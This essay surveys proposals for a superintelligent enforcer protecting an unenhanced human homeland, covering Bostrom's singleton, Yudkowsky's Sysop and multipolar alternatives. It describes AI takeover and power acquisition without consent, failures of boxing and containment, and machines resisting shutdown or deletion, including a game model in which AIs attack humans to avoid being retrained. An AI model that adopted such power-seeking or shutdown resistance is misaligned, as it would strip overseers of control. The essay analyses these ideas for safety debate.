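# A superintelligent enforcer for a protected human homeland

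## What a protected human homeland is and why it might need an enforcer

A protected human homeland is a territory, usually the whole Earth, that a future civilisation keeps for people who stay biological and decline to upgrade their minds. The idea comes from writing about a future in which minds far more capable than any human exist. Some of these minds are AIs, others began as human brains and now run as software, and many people have chosen to join them. The online post *Sanctuary for Humans* suggests walling off the Earth or the Solar System and reserving it for humans forever. Some writers also include an enforcer, a single superintelligence that upholds the homeland's borders and rules.

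The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021), defines a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". A chess program doesn't qualify, however well it plays, because it can only play chess. A system that could do better research than any laboratory and negotiate better than any foreign ministry would be a good candidate. Nobody has built one. Several leading AI companies aim to build "artificial general intelligence", which OpenAI describes as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) says these companies want to go even further.

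A digital mind is any mind that runs on computers. It can be an AI or an emulation, which is a working software copy of a particular person's brain. If an engineer scans her brain and starts two copies in one day, each copy is a digital mind. This ease of copying matters because a population of digital minds could grow as fast as someone could supply the hardware, while raising one biological adult takes about twenty years.

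### Why a treaty or a wall might not hold

*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) illustrates unequal power with gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. Residents of a homeland would be in roughly the same position relative to the minds outside it.

If those minds sign a treaty to leave Earth alone, somebody has to check that they keep it. Bostrom considers this problem for treaties between rival powers in a world with advanced AI. Inspectors can watch a missile being dismantled or visit a reactor, but they would have far more trouble detecting digital minds developing a new weapon or a new generation of AI. Such work may leave little physical trace, and encryption can hide much of the other evidence. Reliable lie detectors would help if anyone could make them, but a leader could order her subordinates to cheat and hide it from her, erase her own memory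 of the order, and then pass the test honestly.

Even perfect detection might not be enough. Some treaties survive because each side can walk away if the other cheats. As Bostrom points out, that threat deters nobody when cheating brings so large an advantage that the cheater no longer cares how the victim responds. Between two nuclear powers this would be an extreme case. Between unenhanced humans and superintelligences it would probably be the normal one, since the residents would have little that the other side needs and no obvious way of hurting it. (The outside minds might keep their word anyway, out of decency or out of concern for their reputation with one another. But that has to be true of all of them, or of enough of them to restrain the rest.)

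A wall around the homeland might not be enough to protect it. Bostrom considers confining an AI to a fixed volume with a barrier that is either hardened or rigged with explosives that go off if it is breached. He doubts that anyone could have much confidence in such a barrier against a superintelligence with versatile tools and building materials. This doubt applies with more force to a homeland's wall, which would have to keep out many minds rather than hold in one, and those minds would have the rest of the Solar System to build with.

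One of his examples shows how an unexpected channel can turn up. Researchers used an evolutionary algorithm, which varies designs and keeps the ones that perform best, to make an oscillator without a capacitor, a part that seemed indispensable. When they first examined the winning circuit, they concluded that it should not work. The algorithm, searching blindly and with no understanding of radio, had made the circuit board's tracks into an aerial, and the circuit was amplifying signals from nearby personal computers.

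A barrier that stops ships but lets messages through leaves the residents open to persuasion. Bostrom thinks an AI with superhuman social skill might need very few bits of communication to get people to do what it wants. A barrier that also stops messages would still not protect the residents from a superintelligence that someone built inside it.

### The enforcer's tasks

An enforcer would therefore have to watch the border, stop attacks from outside, and prevent residents from building dangerous minds of their own.

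Watching the border means tracking ships, probes and signals, since a digital mind is information and could arrive as a transmission. Stopping an attack takes the strength to defeat or deter the attackers. It also takes speed, because they could plan and act much faster than any human commanders.

Of the enforcer's tasks, residents would feel internal policing most. If a self-improving AI turns out to be simple enough to build, a small team or even one person might manage it, a possibility that Wu (2022), in *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, takes from Bostrom. One such project could destroy the homeland from within. Enforcing a ban on such projects would mean monitoring what people do with computers. Bostrom quotes the researcher Carl Shulman on how thorough this monitoring could be. A state could prepare one loyal emulation and copy it billions of times to staff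 its police and bureaucracy, perhaps with one copy for every resident. It could replace each copy with a fresh one after a short period of work, before its loyalties could drift. Shulman notes that the same apparatus could enforce a liberal democratic constitution or a permanent totalitarian state.

All of this must last a very long time if the promise to the residents is to mean anything. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that advanced AI could sustain it that long. An AI system could store a rule, such as a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction, use digital error correction to keep the rule intact, and give mostly unambiguous judgments about unforeseen situations.

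None of these tasks requires the enforcer to run schools, set taxes or settle quarrels between neighbours. Writers who want it to stay out of such matters propose a limited enforcer, which enforces specified limits and otherwise leaves people alone.

### Whether the enforcer would be a singleton

Much of the argument depends on the concept of a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Its powers include preventing any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and exerting effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

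The definition leaves open who or what holds that position. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a friendly superintelligent machine that no other entity could threaten or thwart. Bostrom also allows for a moral code that requires its followers to favour one another, so that holdouts find it in their interest to join until everyone has. In his later book, he adds a treaty that resolves all the important problems of global coordination. A singleton can contain a huge variety of people and groups with their own aims, as a liberal state does. People living under a machine singleton might hardly notice it from day to day, because it could act merely as "a subtle enforcer of certain background conditions", including security, which is very close to the role of the limited enforcer.

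Singletons can be good, bad or neutral. A good one could end arms races and prevent a wasteful scramble for the resources of space. When one state among many goes wrong, some of its people emigrate, rivals overtake or invade it, and reformers can use better-run countries as a model. Bostrom notes that a bad singleton would have no neighbours to provide these checks, and that a singleton, once formed, might be stable forever. He nonetheless thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form one.

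The alternative is a multipolar world, in which no single agent takes over. *Superintelligence 17*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, names the economist Robin Hanson as perhaps the loudest proponent of the view that a multipolar world is more likely.

Whether a homeland's enforcer is a singleton depends on how strong it has to be. Under the 2005 definition, a world government on Earth is not a singleton if independent space colonies are within reach, so a guard that governs Earth and merely deters attacks is not one either. A guard that can beat every outside mind, or any alliance of them, looks very much like a singleton, and its power extends well beyond Earth even if its charter covers only Earth. Bostrom argues that treaties affecting the vital security of rival states need the stronger kind of enforcer, which would in effect have to be "a global superintelligent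 Leviathan".

Wu gives some reason to hope that less would be enough, arguing that the means to resist usually take less time to acquire than the means to dominate. For example, atomic bombs did not give the United States control of the world. But Wu's work is a student dissertation that reasons from human states with broadly similar technology, and the analogy may not hold for a contest between superintelligences.

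### What kind of AI the enforcer would be

Bostrom sorts superintelligent systems into four kinds, which he calls castes. The last column applies them to a homeland.

| Kind | What it does | As a guard |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Answers questions | Tells residents that a fleet is coming and how to stop it |
| Genie | Carries out a high-level command, then waits for the next | Destroys the fleet on request, then stands idle |
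| Sovereign | Pursues broad and possibly very long-range goals under an open-ended mandate | Patrols for centuries and acts without asking |
| Tool | Processes inputs like ordinary software, without a design for pursuing goals | Runs the radar and plots the tracks |

A "sovereign" is an AI system that acts on its own authority, however much or little power it has. *Superintelligence 15*, from the same reading group, points out that an AI that worked in an office and never took over anything would count as one.

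An enforcer would almost certainly have to be a sovereign, mainly because of speed. *Superintelligence 15* observes that human oversight can be prohibitively slow, and that AIs that wait for consent may be unable to compete with those that don't. If an enforcer had to wait for consent before defending the border, the homeland could be lost.

An oracle is safer in one respect, because its makers can box it, which means cutting it off from the world except for its answers. But Bostrom argues that the kinds differ less than they seem to, since an oracle can give step-by-step instructions for whatever a genie would have done, or write the source code for a genie. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) makes the related point that a question-answering system that interacts with a persistent world is already an agent, though it can act only through text.

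Oracles and genies give their operators enormous power, whereas a sovereign could, at least in principle, give no person or group special influence and resist later attempts to corrupt its agenda. This is a serious advantage for residents who cannot leave. Bostrom leaves open how the types rank on safety.

Bostrom argues that replacing a superintelligent agent with a software tool might not remove the danger, even if the tool, like a spreadsheet, is given no goals of its own. Software versatile enough to do the agent's work would need very powerful methods of searching for plans, and the search might produce a plan that begins with acquiring more computers and eliminating the people who could interrupt it. He would prefer that engineers deliberately build an agent and keep its goals in a known place where they can inspect them.

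Boxing and most other external controls do not work on a sovereign, so choosing one makes safety depend almost entirely on alignment. Alignment means making an AI's goals and conduct match what its makers, or humanity, intend. An enforcer told to keep the residents safe could follow its instructions by sedating them all and storing them in vaults, but it would be badly misaligned. Greater intelligence would not by itself fix this. According to the orthogonality thesis, which *The Challenge of Value Alignment* treats as the cornerstone of Bostrom's argument, any level of intelligence is compatible with any goal.

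Corrigibility is an AI's willingness to let its overseers correct it, change it or shut it down. If a corrigible enforcer mistook a hospital's computers for a dangerous mind and moved to destroy them, it would stand down when the residents' council told it to. Engineers cannot take this willingness for granted. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* describes the "off-switch problem", drawn from Russell's work, in which a machine has a reason to stay on whatever its objective, because it cannot fulfil that objective once it is off. Bostrom is similarly doubtful about a "stop" button on a genie. The button works for harmless errors, but the genie will ignore it if carrying out the existing command has become its final goal. Corrigibility can also conflict with the resistance to hijacking that made a sovereign attractive, since an enforcer that obeys the residents' council may obey whoever captures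 the council.

Some writers want a single enforcer like the Sysop, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2001 term for a superintelligence that acts as the operating system for all matter in the Solar System. Others want many powers that hold one another in check, with none at the top. A third group objects that any such protector is a master, however kindly it behaves, because the power to interfere at will is already what the philosopher Philip Pettit calls domination. They disagree about what the enforcer would have to value, whether it would go on keeping Earth for humans when digital minds want it, what could stop it from becoming a ruler, and whether somebody has to solve alignment first.

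## The case for one enforcer, from the Sysop proposal of 2001

A treaty to leave Earth alone is worth little if nobody can make the stronger side keep it. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) proposed the Sysop, "a living peace treaty with the power to enforce itself". The name is old computing slang for a system operator. Most of the nearly book-length study, which he wrote at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), is about how to build a Friendly AI, his term for one that helps humans and doesn't harm them. The few pages on the Sysop contain a fairly complete design, which includes a place for people who stay human, and two arguments for having a single enforcer.

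### How the Sysop would take charge

The design starts with the Transition Guide, Yudkowsky's name for a Friendly AI that has improved itself well beyond the human level and must decide how much power to acquire. Yudkowsky thinks it should acquire as much as possible, as fast as possible. He thinks people fear power because humans evolved a tendency to abuse it, and he sees no reason to expect the same tendency in a mind with a different origin. His recommendation depends on the claim that power corrupts only humans, and he wants the AI to be able to judge that claim for itself.

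If the AI's intelligence rises very quickly, he expects events to go roughly like this:

1. The Transition Guide develops nanotechnology, meaning machinery on the scale of molecules, by the quickest route available.
2. It builds the Sysop or turns itself into one.
3. The Sysop sweeps the Earth with microscopic robots, or with something finer if physics allows.
4. It offers every living person a choice. She can upload, which means moving her mind from her brain to a computer, and receive an equal share of the Solar System. Or she can stay on Earth, either for good or while she thinks about it.

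Yudkowsky doesn't say what the sweep is for. Presumably it lets the Sysop observe and act everywhere before anyone can build a rival. Nobody votes on any of this. People get their choice at the fourth step, when the Sysop is already in place, and it can still reach those who stay on Earth.

He was optimistic about the first step. He thought an AI that could solve protein folding could get nanotechnology about as fast as commercial laboratories could turn its designs into DNA and then into proteins. AI programs have since become very good at predicting how proteins fold, and no such nanotechnology has followed, though he was imagining a far more general intelligence than a folding program.

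Each of the six billion people alive in 2001 would own an equal share of the Solar System, with about a third of the mass of Ceres, the largest object in the asteroid belt. Nearly all of that mass would be in the Sun. Rich and poor would get the same share, since a superintelligence with nanotechnology has no use for anyone's money.

But digital minds can copy themselves, which could ruin an equal division almost at once. Suppose the Sysop redivided everything whenever a new mind appeared, and one uploaded man doubled his numbers thirty-three times. There would be more than eight billion of him, and together they would own over half the Solar System. Yudkowsky imagines humanity copying itself into abject poverty within three subjective seconds.

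His solution is to divide the Solar System once, among the people alive at the time, and to track ownership from then on. Nobody may create a new citizen without giving it at least one Minimum Living Space, an endowment of matter, energy and computing power. He suggests that this might be enough for a mind beyond the human level to run at full speed and keep forming memories until the end of the universe, or at least until mining probes get back from Alpha Centauri. Under this rule, the man who wants thirty-three doublings has to divide his own holding, and he has to stop when the pieces get down to the minimum. His neighbours lose nothing. (Yudkowsky also allows that new computing power might become so plentiful that nobody would need the rule.)

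Within its rules, the Sysop does whatever people ask, including making them superintelligent. It won't kill someone for you, let you use more than your share of resources, or upload somebody who hasn't agreed. Someone who dislikes the appearance of interference could have an interface she never notices. She could do as she pleased with any matter she controlled, but if she tried to turn it into a laser aimed at your house, she would get the equivalent of an "illegal operation" error.

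Yudkowsky admits that this picture sounds like a child's fantasy, and he offers it only to show that an all-powerful system need not meddle. It also shows how the Sysop differs from a state. Police and courts often act after a crime and rely on people's fear of punishment. The Sysop would have nothing to punish, because nobody could finish building the laser. Prevention is gentler than prison, but it would also stop people from breaking a rule that turns out to be bad.

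### The people who stay on Earth

Yudkowsky uses the word "pedestrian" for a person who chooses to keep to human limits and twentieth-century technology. In his analogy, pedestrians are slow and walk through rain and snow while sensible people travel in air-conditioned cars, but they still have rights, and drivers can't run them over. What he calls "Old Earth" might become a reserve for them.

He doesn't promise this. The refuge would come about only if people wanted it, and he suspects that the whole scenario owes too much to human habits of thought. Nor does he propose a charter that reserves Earth whatever happens. His standard is proportion: Earth is a tiny fraction of the Solar System's mass, and if at least that fraction of humanity decides to stay, it seems fair to let them have it. (The fraction is about three in a million, or some 18,000 of the six billion people then alive. Whether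 mass is the right measure is a separate dispute.)

The Sysop would also stay on Earth, though Yudkowsky hopes it would be completely unobtrusive. It would prevent a resident from setting up a society where she could torture digital minds, and from trying to assimilate the other refugees. It would even stop her from using her home computer to create an AI that could suffer torment. The general rules would still apply, so it would block murders and stop anyone from uploading a resident by force.

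The ban on tormentable AIs would reach furthest into private life. A farmer with no electricity would probably never notice the Sysop, but it would have to know what every computer on Earth was running to tell a teenager's video game from a suffering mind. The homeland, though a refuge from advanced technology, would depend on constant supervision by the Sysop, the most advanced technology in existence.

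### Turning over cards until the ace of spades

Yudkowsky develops his arguments from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*. In the novel, most humans have become software and live in "polises", each a computer perhaps a few metres across with trillions of inhabitants or more. A few biological humans remain on Earth. Everybody is at peace, and Yudkowsky complains that Egan never explains why. He doesn't think freedom, immortality and wealth are enough to explain the peace, because a single aggressor can start a war.

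Much then depends on whether attack or defence is stronger at the limit of technology. Attack became much stronger than defence in the twentieth century, and no existing shield can withstand a direct hit from a nuclear weapon. Yudkowsky says that either could be stronger in the end, and he argues for a single enforcer in both cases.

Suppose that attack beats defence, and that each new superintelligence founds its own polis so that everyone can live under their preferred definition of Friendliness. Most of these superintelligences are good, and a few are evil but keep to themselves. Sooner or later one is an aggressor, and it swallows everyone in the Solar System who isn't already protected by the impregnable defences of an older superintelligence. Yudkowsky compares this to flipping through a deck of cards, where anyone who keeps going will eventually turn up the ace of spades.

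He gives no numbers, so the ones here are only illustrative. If each new superintelligence has an independent probability *p* of being an aggressor, the probability that peace lasts through *n* arrivals is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1%, that probability is 37% for 100 arrivals and 0.7% for 500.

A single enforcer that prevents all later aggression but has a 30% chance of being bad itself offers a 70% chance of peace. The world without an enforcer has better odds for the first 35 arrivals. At the 36th, its chance of peace falls just below 70%, and the enforcer has better odds. In general, this change happens at the first whole number of arrivals above ln(1 − *q*) / ln(1 − *p*), where *q* is the chance that the enforcer is bad. The table gives this number for a few other values.

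| Chance that each newcomer is an aggressor | Arrivals until an enforcer with a 30% chance of being bad is the better bet | With a 60% chance | With a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 357 | 916 | 2,302 |
| 1% | 36 | 92 | 230 |
| 5% | 7 | 18 | 45 |

People take the risk of a bad enforcer only once, but every new arrival brings another risk of an aggressor. Even if each of those risks is small, together they eventually exceed almost any single risk. By this reasoning, people should accept an enforcer that is 90% likely to be bad if enough newcomers are coming. That conclusion is a reason to examine the assumptions closely.

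The assumption of independence is probably the weakest. If developers copy one another's methods, their superintelligences may turn out good or bad together. In the extreme case, there is a 1% chance that a shared flaw makes them all aggressors and a 99% chance that none are. Peace then has a 99% chance of surviving however many arrive, so the enforcer with a 30% chance of being bad is never the safer choice.

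The calculation also assumes that the victims are undefended, so one aggressor is enough to end the peace. If the first ten good superintelligences could together defeat any newcomer, only the first ten arrivals would matter, and the probability that peace survived them would be about 90%. People who believe that many powers could keep the peace expect something like this. In Yudkowsky's own version, minds protected by older defences survive the aggressor and everyone else dies. Unenhanced humans on an unguarded Earth would be among the dead, so the assumption is more plausible for them than for a well-armed polis.

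The argument assumes that the enforcer has only one chance to go wrong, which favors the enforcer. If a good enforcer had a 1% chance of turning bad in each century, its odds of staying good would fall along the same curve, to 37% after ten thousand years. In a later post, *What I Think, If Not Why* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he says that a Friendly AI should have a guarantee that its values will stay fixed through a billion successive changes to its own code. Nobody has produced such a guarantee for a real AI system.

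The 30% figure may, however, be too high. If the enforcer were only as likely to be an aggressor as any other arrival, that chance would be 1%, and the enforcer would be the better choice from the second arrival onwards. The higher figure allows for an enforcer that attacks nobody but rules badly. The comparison also counts a bad enforcer and a victorious aggressor as equally terrible, although some bad enforcers might only be overbearing, and others might keep people alive in conditions worse than death.

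### Cruel societies behind perfect defences

Suppose instead that defence wins. The deck of cards is then no longer dangerous, because aggressors cannot break into a polis, but rescuers cannot break in either. Yudkowsky imagines a "hell polis", where a ruling class creates countless trillions of sentient beings and tortures them. If the defences are perfect, nobody outside can stop the torture. He considers this moral problem even worse than war because of its scale. A computer a few metres across could hold far more victims than there have ever been human beings.

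This argument depends on digital minds being able to suffer, which Yudkowsky takes for granted. If they can, it is harder to rebut than the deck-of-cards argument. If each polis has a 1% chance of being cruel, 500 polises will contain five cruel ones on average, whether or not the cases are independent. An alliance of decent polises doesn't help, because the walls keep allies out too.

An enforcer that arrived after people had put up their defenses would be as helpless as everyone else, so it has to come first and underlie every society built afterwards. Yudkowsky therefore makes the Sysop an operating system, at first for the Solar System and later for all of human space. Communities could still live by their own rules, using "Sysop skins", his term for virtual operating systems that run on top of the real one. If somebody wrote a skin that let them create and abuse another sentient being,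 the underlying system would step in. Yudkowsky strongly doubts that the future will look like this, because the scenario isn't strange enough.

For a protected homeland, the two dangers call for enforcers of very different reach. To protect Earth from aggressors, an enforcer must be able to defeat any newcomer and detect one while it is still being developed. To prevent hell polises, it needs access to every computer in the Solar System, including those that pose no threat to Earth. Someone who cares only about the safety of unenhanced humans could choose a less intrusive enforcer that does only the first job. She would then have to accept that, if defence beats offence, there may be places full of torture that her enforcer never enters.

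### Bostrom's reasons for wanting a singleton

Yudkowsky's two arguments concern aggression and cruelty. Bostrom gives reasons for a single highest authority that would apply even if every power were peaceful and decent. In the mailing-list message *Re: SI: Singleton and programming* (Bostrom, 1998), he took one of these reasons from Hanson's model of a Darwinian race to colonise space. The competitors in that model burn up the resources they are racing for, and Bostrom concluded that a world with a single highest authority, or singleton, would avoid this waste.

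His 2005 note adds two problems that perhaps only a singleton could solve and that bear more directly on people who decline enhancement. One is extreme inequality. A state, an elite or even a single person might gain a decisive technological lead and use it to harm everyone else or take enormous resources. The winner might well then form a singleton. Bostrom points out that a singleton set up in advance could share the benefits more equally, as the Sysop's equal division is meant to do.

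The remaining problem is evolution. When minds compete and copy themselves, the kinds that leave the most copies take over, and Bostrom sees no firm reason to expect that these will be kinds anyone would want. A singleton could deliberately change which kinds succeed. Yudkowsky's Minimum Living Space is a small example, because it removes the advantage of copying oneself faster than others. Without some such rule, pedestrians would lose out very quickly, because each couple has at most a few children in a lifetime.

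These are good reasons for coordination at the highest level, but they don't show that a machine has to provide it. A democratic world republic, which also fits Bostrom's definition of a singleton, might solve the same problems. Bostrom also acknowledges that a singleton would concentrate civilisation's risks in one place, and that some kinds would add layers of bureaucracy. Trying to create one by force while other groups still had significant power could be dangerous, though he adds that trying to prevent one could sometimes be dangerous too. The Transition Guide would avoid a fight only by being so far ahead that nobody could resist it.

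A good singleton might reduce the danger of uniformity by deliberately maintaining a variety of societies inside itself, and Old Earth could be one of them. A society of unenhanced humans would differ from the others about as much as a society could, which gives an enforcer a reason to preserve a human homeland that doesn't depend on what its residents deserve.

### A means that the AI may drop

Yudkowsky wants programmers to build a Friendly AI, which he predicts will decide to become a Sysop, rather than build a Sysop themselves. He treats the Sysop as a subgoal, desirable only because of its expected results. If someone showed that neither the deck of cards nor the hell polis was a real problem, or that a Sysop wouldn't help, he would have no reason to favour one.

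He lists several claims that, if true, would push a Friendly AI towards many independent civilisations: that no single entity can be trusted with power, that it is unsafe to put all one's eggs in one basket, that the people who hate Sysops would suffer more frustration than the people in hell polises, and that it is morally unacceptable to impose any one underlying rule on everybody. He calls all of these factual statements, which is a strange description of the last one. A person who objects on principle to having a Sysop over her isn't making a prediction, so measuring the consequences won't settle the matter for her.

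Three months before the book came out, a correspondent named Jim Fehlinger pressed Yudkowsky on what could happen to a Sysop over an eternity. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: Sysop vs. Liberty*, replied that nobody would have programmed the Sysop to be one. If pressures were great enough to break the arrangement, the Sysop would conclude that the arrangement no longer served Friendliness and would give up the role. People could then leave in a "lifeboat", free of any Sysop. Torture and child abuse might return, but the alternative in this scenario was extinction. If a Sysop turned out to be unnecessary from the start, a Friendly superintelligence would never become one.

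This answer is reasonable if circumstances change but the AI's judgement stays sound. Fehlinger had also asked what would happen if the Sysop started to get "a little dotty", and here the answer is much weaker, because the mind deciding whether to step down is the one that has gone wrong. He also asked whether people could leave in ordinary times, by splitting off a universe of their own and never coming back. If the hell polis argument is right, a Sysop could hardly allow this, since a person who left for good could create victims where nobody could reach them.

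### What Yudkowsky has said since

Yudkowsky later told readers on his home page to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. He nevertheless kept the idea of an unobtrusive enforcer in his later writing, in a more cautious form.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposes that the AI work out what humanity would want on better reflection and let that determine the arrangements. He guesses that a good arrangement would be a small set of background rules that work like laws of nature and leave the details of people's lives alone. An ordinary person should be able to learn all of them in a reasonable time. He pictures this as a breathing space for humanity to grow up in, and says it wouldn't last forever.

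By then he no longer knew whether consent should settle everything, though he says he used to be the kind of libertarian who would forbid even the smallest touch without it. One of his reasons is that a baby has no wish to become an adult human, because that plan exists only in its genes and its parents. An AI that followed a baby's wishes exactly might turn it into a superintelligent infant that never grew up. The rules in the 2001 design protect each individual's will, so it is hard to see what a Sysop should do with a baby.

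Yudkowsky also returns to the hell polis in his 2004 work. He worries that a selfish majority might choose a rule that lets anyone do anything with their own computing power, including creating innocent minds and torturing them. He thinks programmers who wrote in a ban beforehand would be taking over the world, so he allows them at most a final check and an off switch. Preventing such torture was one of his main reasons for predicting a Sysop in 2001, but by 2004 he was prepared to start a process that might permit it if nobody used the switch.

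In the 2008 post, he describes himself as strongly individualistic and says that his most painful memories are of people who thought they knew better than him and tried to act on his behalf. The beneficial superintelligence he tries to picture sets up a world with better rules, fades into the background, "silent as the laws of Nature once were", and vanishes when nobody needs it any more. He does not allow himself to program this preference into the AI. Hanson, who was arguing with him, replied that many people would still regard creating such an AI as an act of war against them.

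An enforcer that eventually disappears suits a humanity that is growing able to look after itself. Pedestrians have chosen not to grow in that way. They will stay as weak as they were at the start, so they will need a guard for as long as anyone stronger can reach them.

Yudkowsky's reasons for wanting the enforcer to keep quiet are clearest in *Free to Optimize* (Yudkowsky, 2009). He imagines an AI that ensures you have at least a million dollars. It predicts that you will earn $999,750 on your own, so it gives you $250. Its intervention looks small, but it would have given you the full million if it had predicted that you would do no work, so you were going to end up with a million whatever you did. An AI that gave everyone a flat million and then left them alone would have helped you far more and controlled you less, because every dollar you then earned would have made a difference.

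By this standard, an enforcer could be almost unnoticeable in daily life and still take away people's control over their futures. Yudkowsky would prefer the help to come as stable rules that people can understand and use for their own purposes. Pilots, for example, don't pray for exceptions to gravity, because they know how it works and that it doesn't change to suit anyone's needs.

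## The case for many powers and no single enforcer

An enforcer with clear, stable rules is still a single mind. If its makers get its values wrong, nobody else will be strong enough to overrule it. Some writers would instead keep many powers, including states, companies and AIs, all bound by common rules and none able to take over. A power that turned on the homeland would have to contend with the others, and a flaw in one mind would be less likely to ruin everyone.

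Peterson, Miller and Duettmann make this case against Bostrom and Yudkowsky in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*. (The paper, from about 2017, came out of the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that studies future technologies.) They object that giving one AI the right goal requires first settling what humans really want. Philosophers have disagreed about that for thousands of years, and the technology will probably arrive before they agree. They also think the plan repeats an old mistake. Political philosophers long asked who should rule, and in the paper's account they made progress only when they asked whether there had to be a single ruler.

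### Civilisation as a superintelligence

Peterson and colleagues think civilisation as a whole is already a superintelligence. They borrow a thought experiment in which someone passes problems and rewards through the window of a closed box. If the box holds algae and fish, it can do little more than turn light into chemical energy. If it holds a person, it can solve a much broader range of problems, and if it holds an industrial civilisation, it can solve vastly more.

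Civilisation in this sense has no goals of its own. But many dealings between people are voluntary, and people agree to them because they expect to gain, so civilisation tends, imperfectly, towards changes that help somebody and harm nobody. The proposal is to strengthen this tendency and let AIs join as traders and partners, working for many owners with different goals. The argument is that states and large corporations are already far more capable than any one person, and civilisation has largely survived them.

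The comparison leaves out the human workers on whom every state and corporation so far has depended. They need to eat, they talk to their families, and they sometimes refuse orders. A corporation made entirely of AIs would have no such people to hold it back.

The common rules are modeled on the United States Constitution. On this reading, its framers cared more about avoiding tyranny than about designing the best government. They set the branches against one another and accepted that government would be slower. For a homeland, a similar rule might be that no power may land a ship on Earth without the consent of several rivals. A single corrupted AI could not change that rule, but the rule could also delay a ship carrying medicine.

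### Secure computers and watchers that watch one another

Such rules depend on computers that no member can break into. Peterson and colleagues say that engineers have known most of the necessary techniques since the 1960s and 1970s. One is capability-based security, in which a program can access only what it has explicit permission to use. A game could save your scores, for instance, but never read your letters. Few systems work this way, because trillions of dollars' worth of software rests on less secure foundations and hardly anyone will pay to rebuild it. The hope is that secure systems can grow up inside the old ones and gradually replace them, as personal computers replaced mainframes.

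Their best example is seL4, a small operating-system core with a mathematical proof of its security. When they wrote, it was the only software that had withstood a particularly demanding kind of full-scale test attack. If such a proof is correct, it holds however intelligent the attacker is. This is probably the best reason to think defence could beat a superintelligence, at least in software.

But the proof assumes that the hardware does what its designers specified, and a manufacturer could hide a trap door in the chip. One remedy is to lay out the circuits differently on every chip, so that no hidden flaw would work on most of them. This would make the machine at least ten times slower, in a market where even a 3% penalty usually prevents adoption. Programs running on a secure foundation can also have faults. Hackers took $60 million from a program called the DAO, which ran on the Ethereum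 blockchain, although Ethereum itself worked as intended.

The powers would also have to check that nobody was preparing an attack with engineered germs or molecular machines, which a few people in a small laboratory might do. A government could watch everyone, but Peterson and colleagues think this tends to lead to abuse. If citizens could watch the government in return, there would be less abuse but no privacy. They prefer a decentralised network of automatic monitors that keep their observations private and alert humans only when those observations meet criteria everyone has agreed on beforehand.

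William Binney, then a senior official at the US National Security Agency, tried something similar with ThinThread, a program that encrypted data about individuals and unlocked it only if a judge found probable cause. The program ended just before the attacks of September 11, 2001, and a similar system without those protections eventually replaced it, so the technology could protect privacy only while the people in charge wanted it to.

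To protect a homeland, the network would have to act as well as watch. In an "active shield", a term from the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler, the monitors would stop attacks and take physical action against any monitor that malfunctioned. Anyone could inspect the design, and all the powers would switch it on together.

Peterson and colleagues acknowledge that this would be an effective monopoly of force. If it worked, it would do most of an enforcer's job, and it might count as a singleton under Bostrom's definition, which allows the highest authority to be a treaty or a republic. The main difference from the Sysop is that no single mind or institution would control it.

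The hardest part may be getting to the day when everyone switches the shield on. The powers could design it well before anyone could build it, so each would know that a rival might finish first and attack. That fear would be a reason to strike early, even if nobody wanted a war. The paper has no simple answer to this.

### Whether one project could outrun the rest

None of this helps if one AI project pulls far ahead before the others can react. Hanson, who debated this with Yudkowsky in 2008, doubts that will happen. The case for his view is that a project depends on chips, tools and ideas from the rest of the world, and that rivals can buy, copy or rediscover its improvements. To pull ahead, it would have to improve faster on its own than all the others do by learning from one another.

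How likely this is depends heavily on the rate of growth. Suppose a project begins with 1% of the world's research capacity and everyone else's doubles each year. If the project's capacity doubles every six months, it will take more than six years to match the rest combined, leaving years for its secrets to leak. If it doubles every month, it will take about seven months.

Peterson and colleagues expect the knowledge of how to build such AIs to spread rapidly. Yet they agree with Bostrom that a sudden leap by one AI is more likely than a gradual rise of many. They reply that people able to give this AI the right goal should also be able to stop it from taking over, and could spread its abilities among many owners instead. It is not obvious that being able to set the AI's goal brings these other abilities, because a team might control its own AI very well and have no influence over the owners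 of the next hundred AIs.

### Rights that give AIs a reason to keep the peace

Shared rules last longer if the strongest members benefit from following them. Salib and Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that the law could make compliance beneficial even for AIs whose goals conflict with those of humans.

Under current law, an AI is its maker's property. A company can delete or retrain an AI that has the wrong goals, so a capable AI has a reason to resist. Since the police and the government would side with the company, the AI also has a reason to disable humans in general. Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, model this as a game between humans and AIs. Each side can either attack the other to disempower it permanently or leave it in peace. They chose the game's payoffs for illustration.

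| What the two sides do | Payoffs under current law | Payoffs when AIs have private-law rights |
|---|---|---|
| Both attack | 1,000 each | 1,000 each |
| Only one attacks | 5,000 for the attacker, 0 for the victim | 5,000 for the attacker, 0 for the victim |
| Neither attacks | 3,000 each | More than 5,000 each, from repeated trade |

Under current law, the two sides face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Attacking a peaceful opponent brings 5,000 instead of 3,000, and if the opponent attacks too, it brings 1,000 instead of nothing. Both sides therefore attack and end up with 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each if both had stayed peaceful.

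Simply forbidding companies to delete AIs might not help much. In one version of the model the ban works, because an exploited AI gets 1,500 by obeying and only 1,000 by rebelling. But if a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no protection of this kind works. Humans would have to give the AI more than 1,000 to keep it obedient, which would leave them with less than the 3,000 they could get by not exploiting it. Every such protection also requires humans to give something up, so the AI has reason to doubt that they will honour it.

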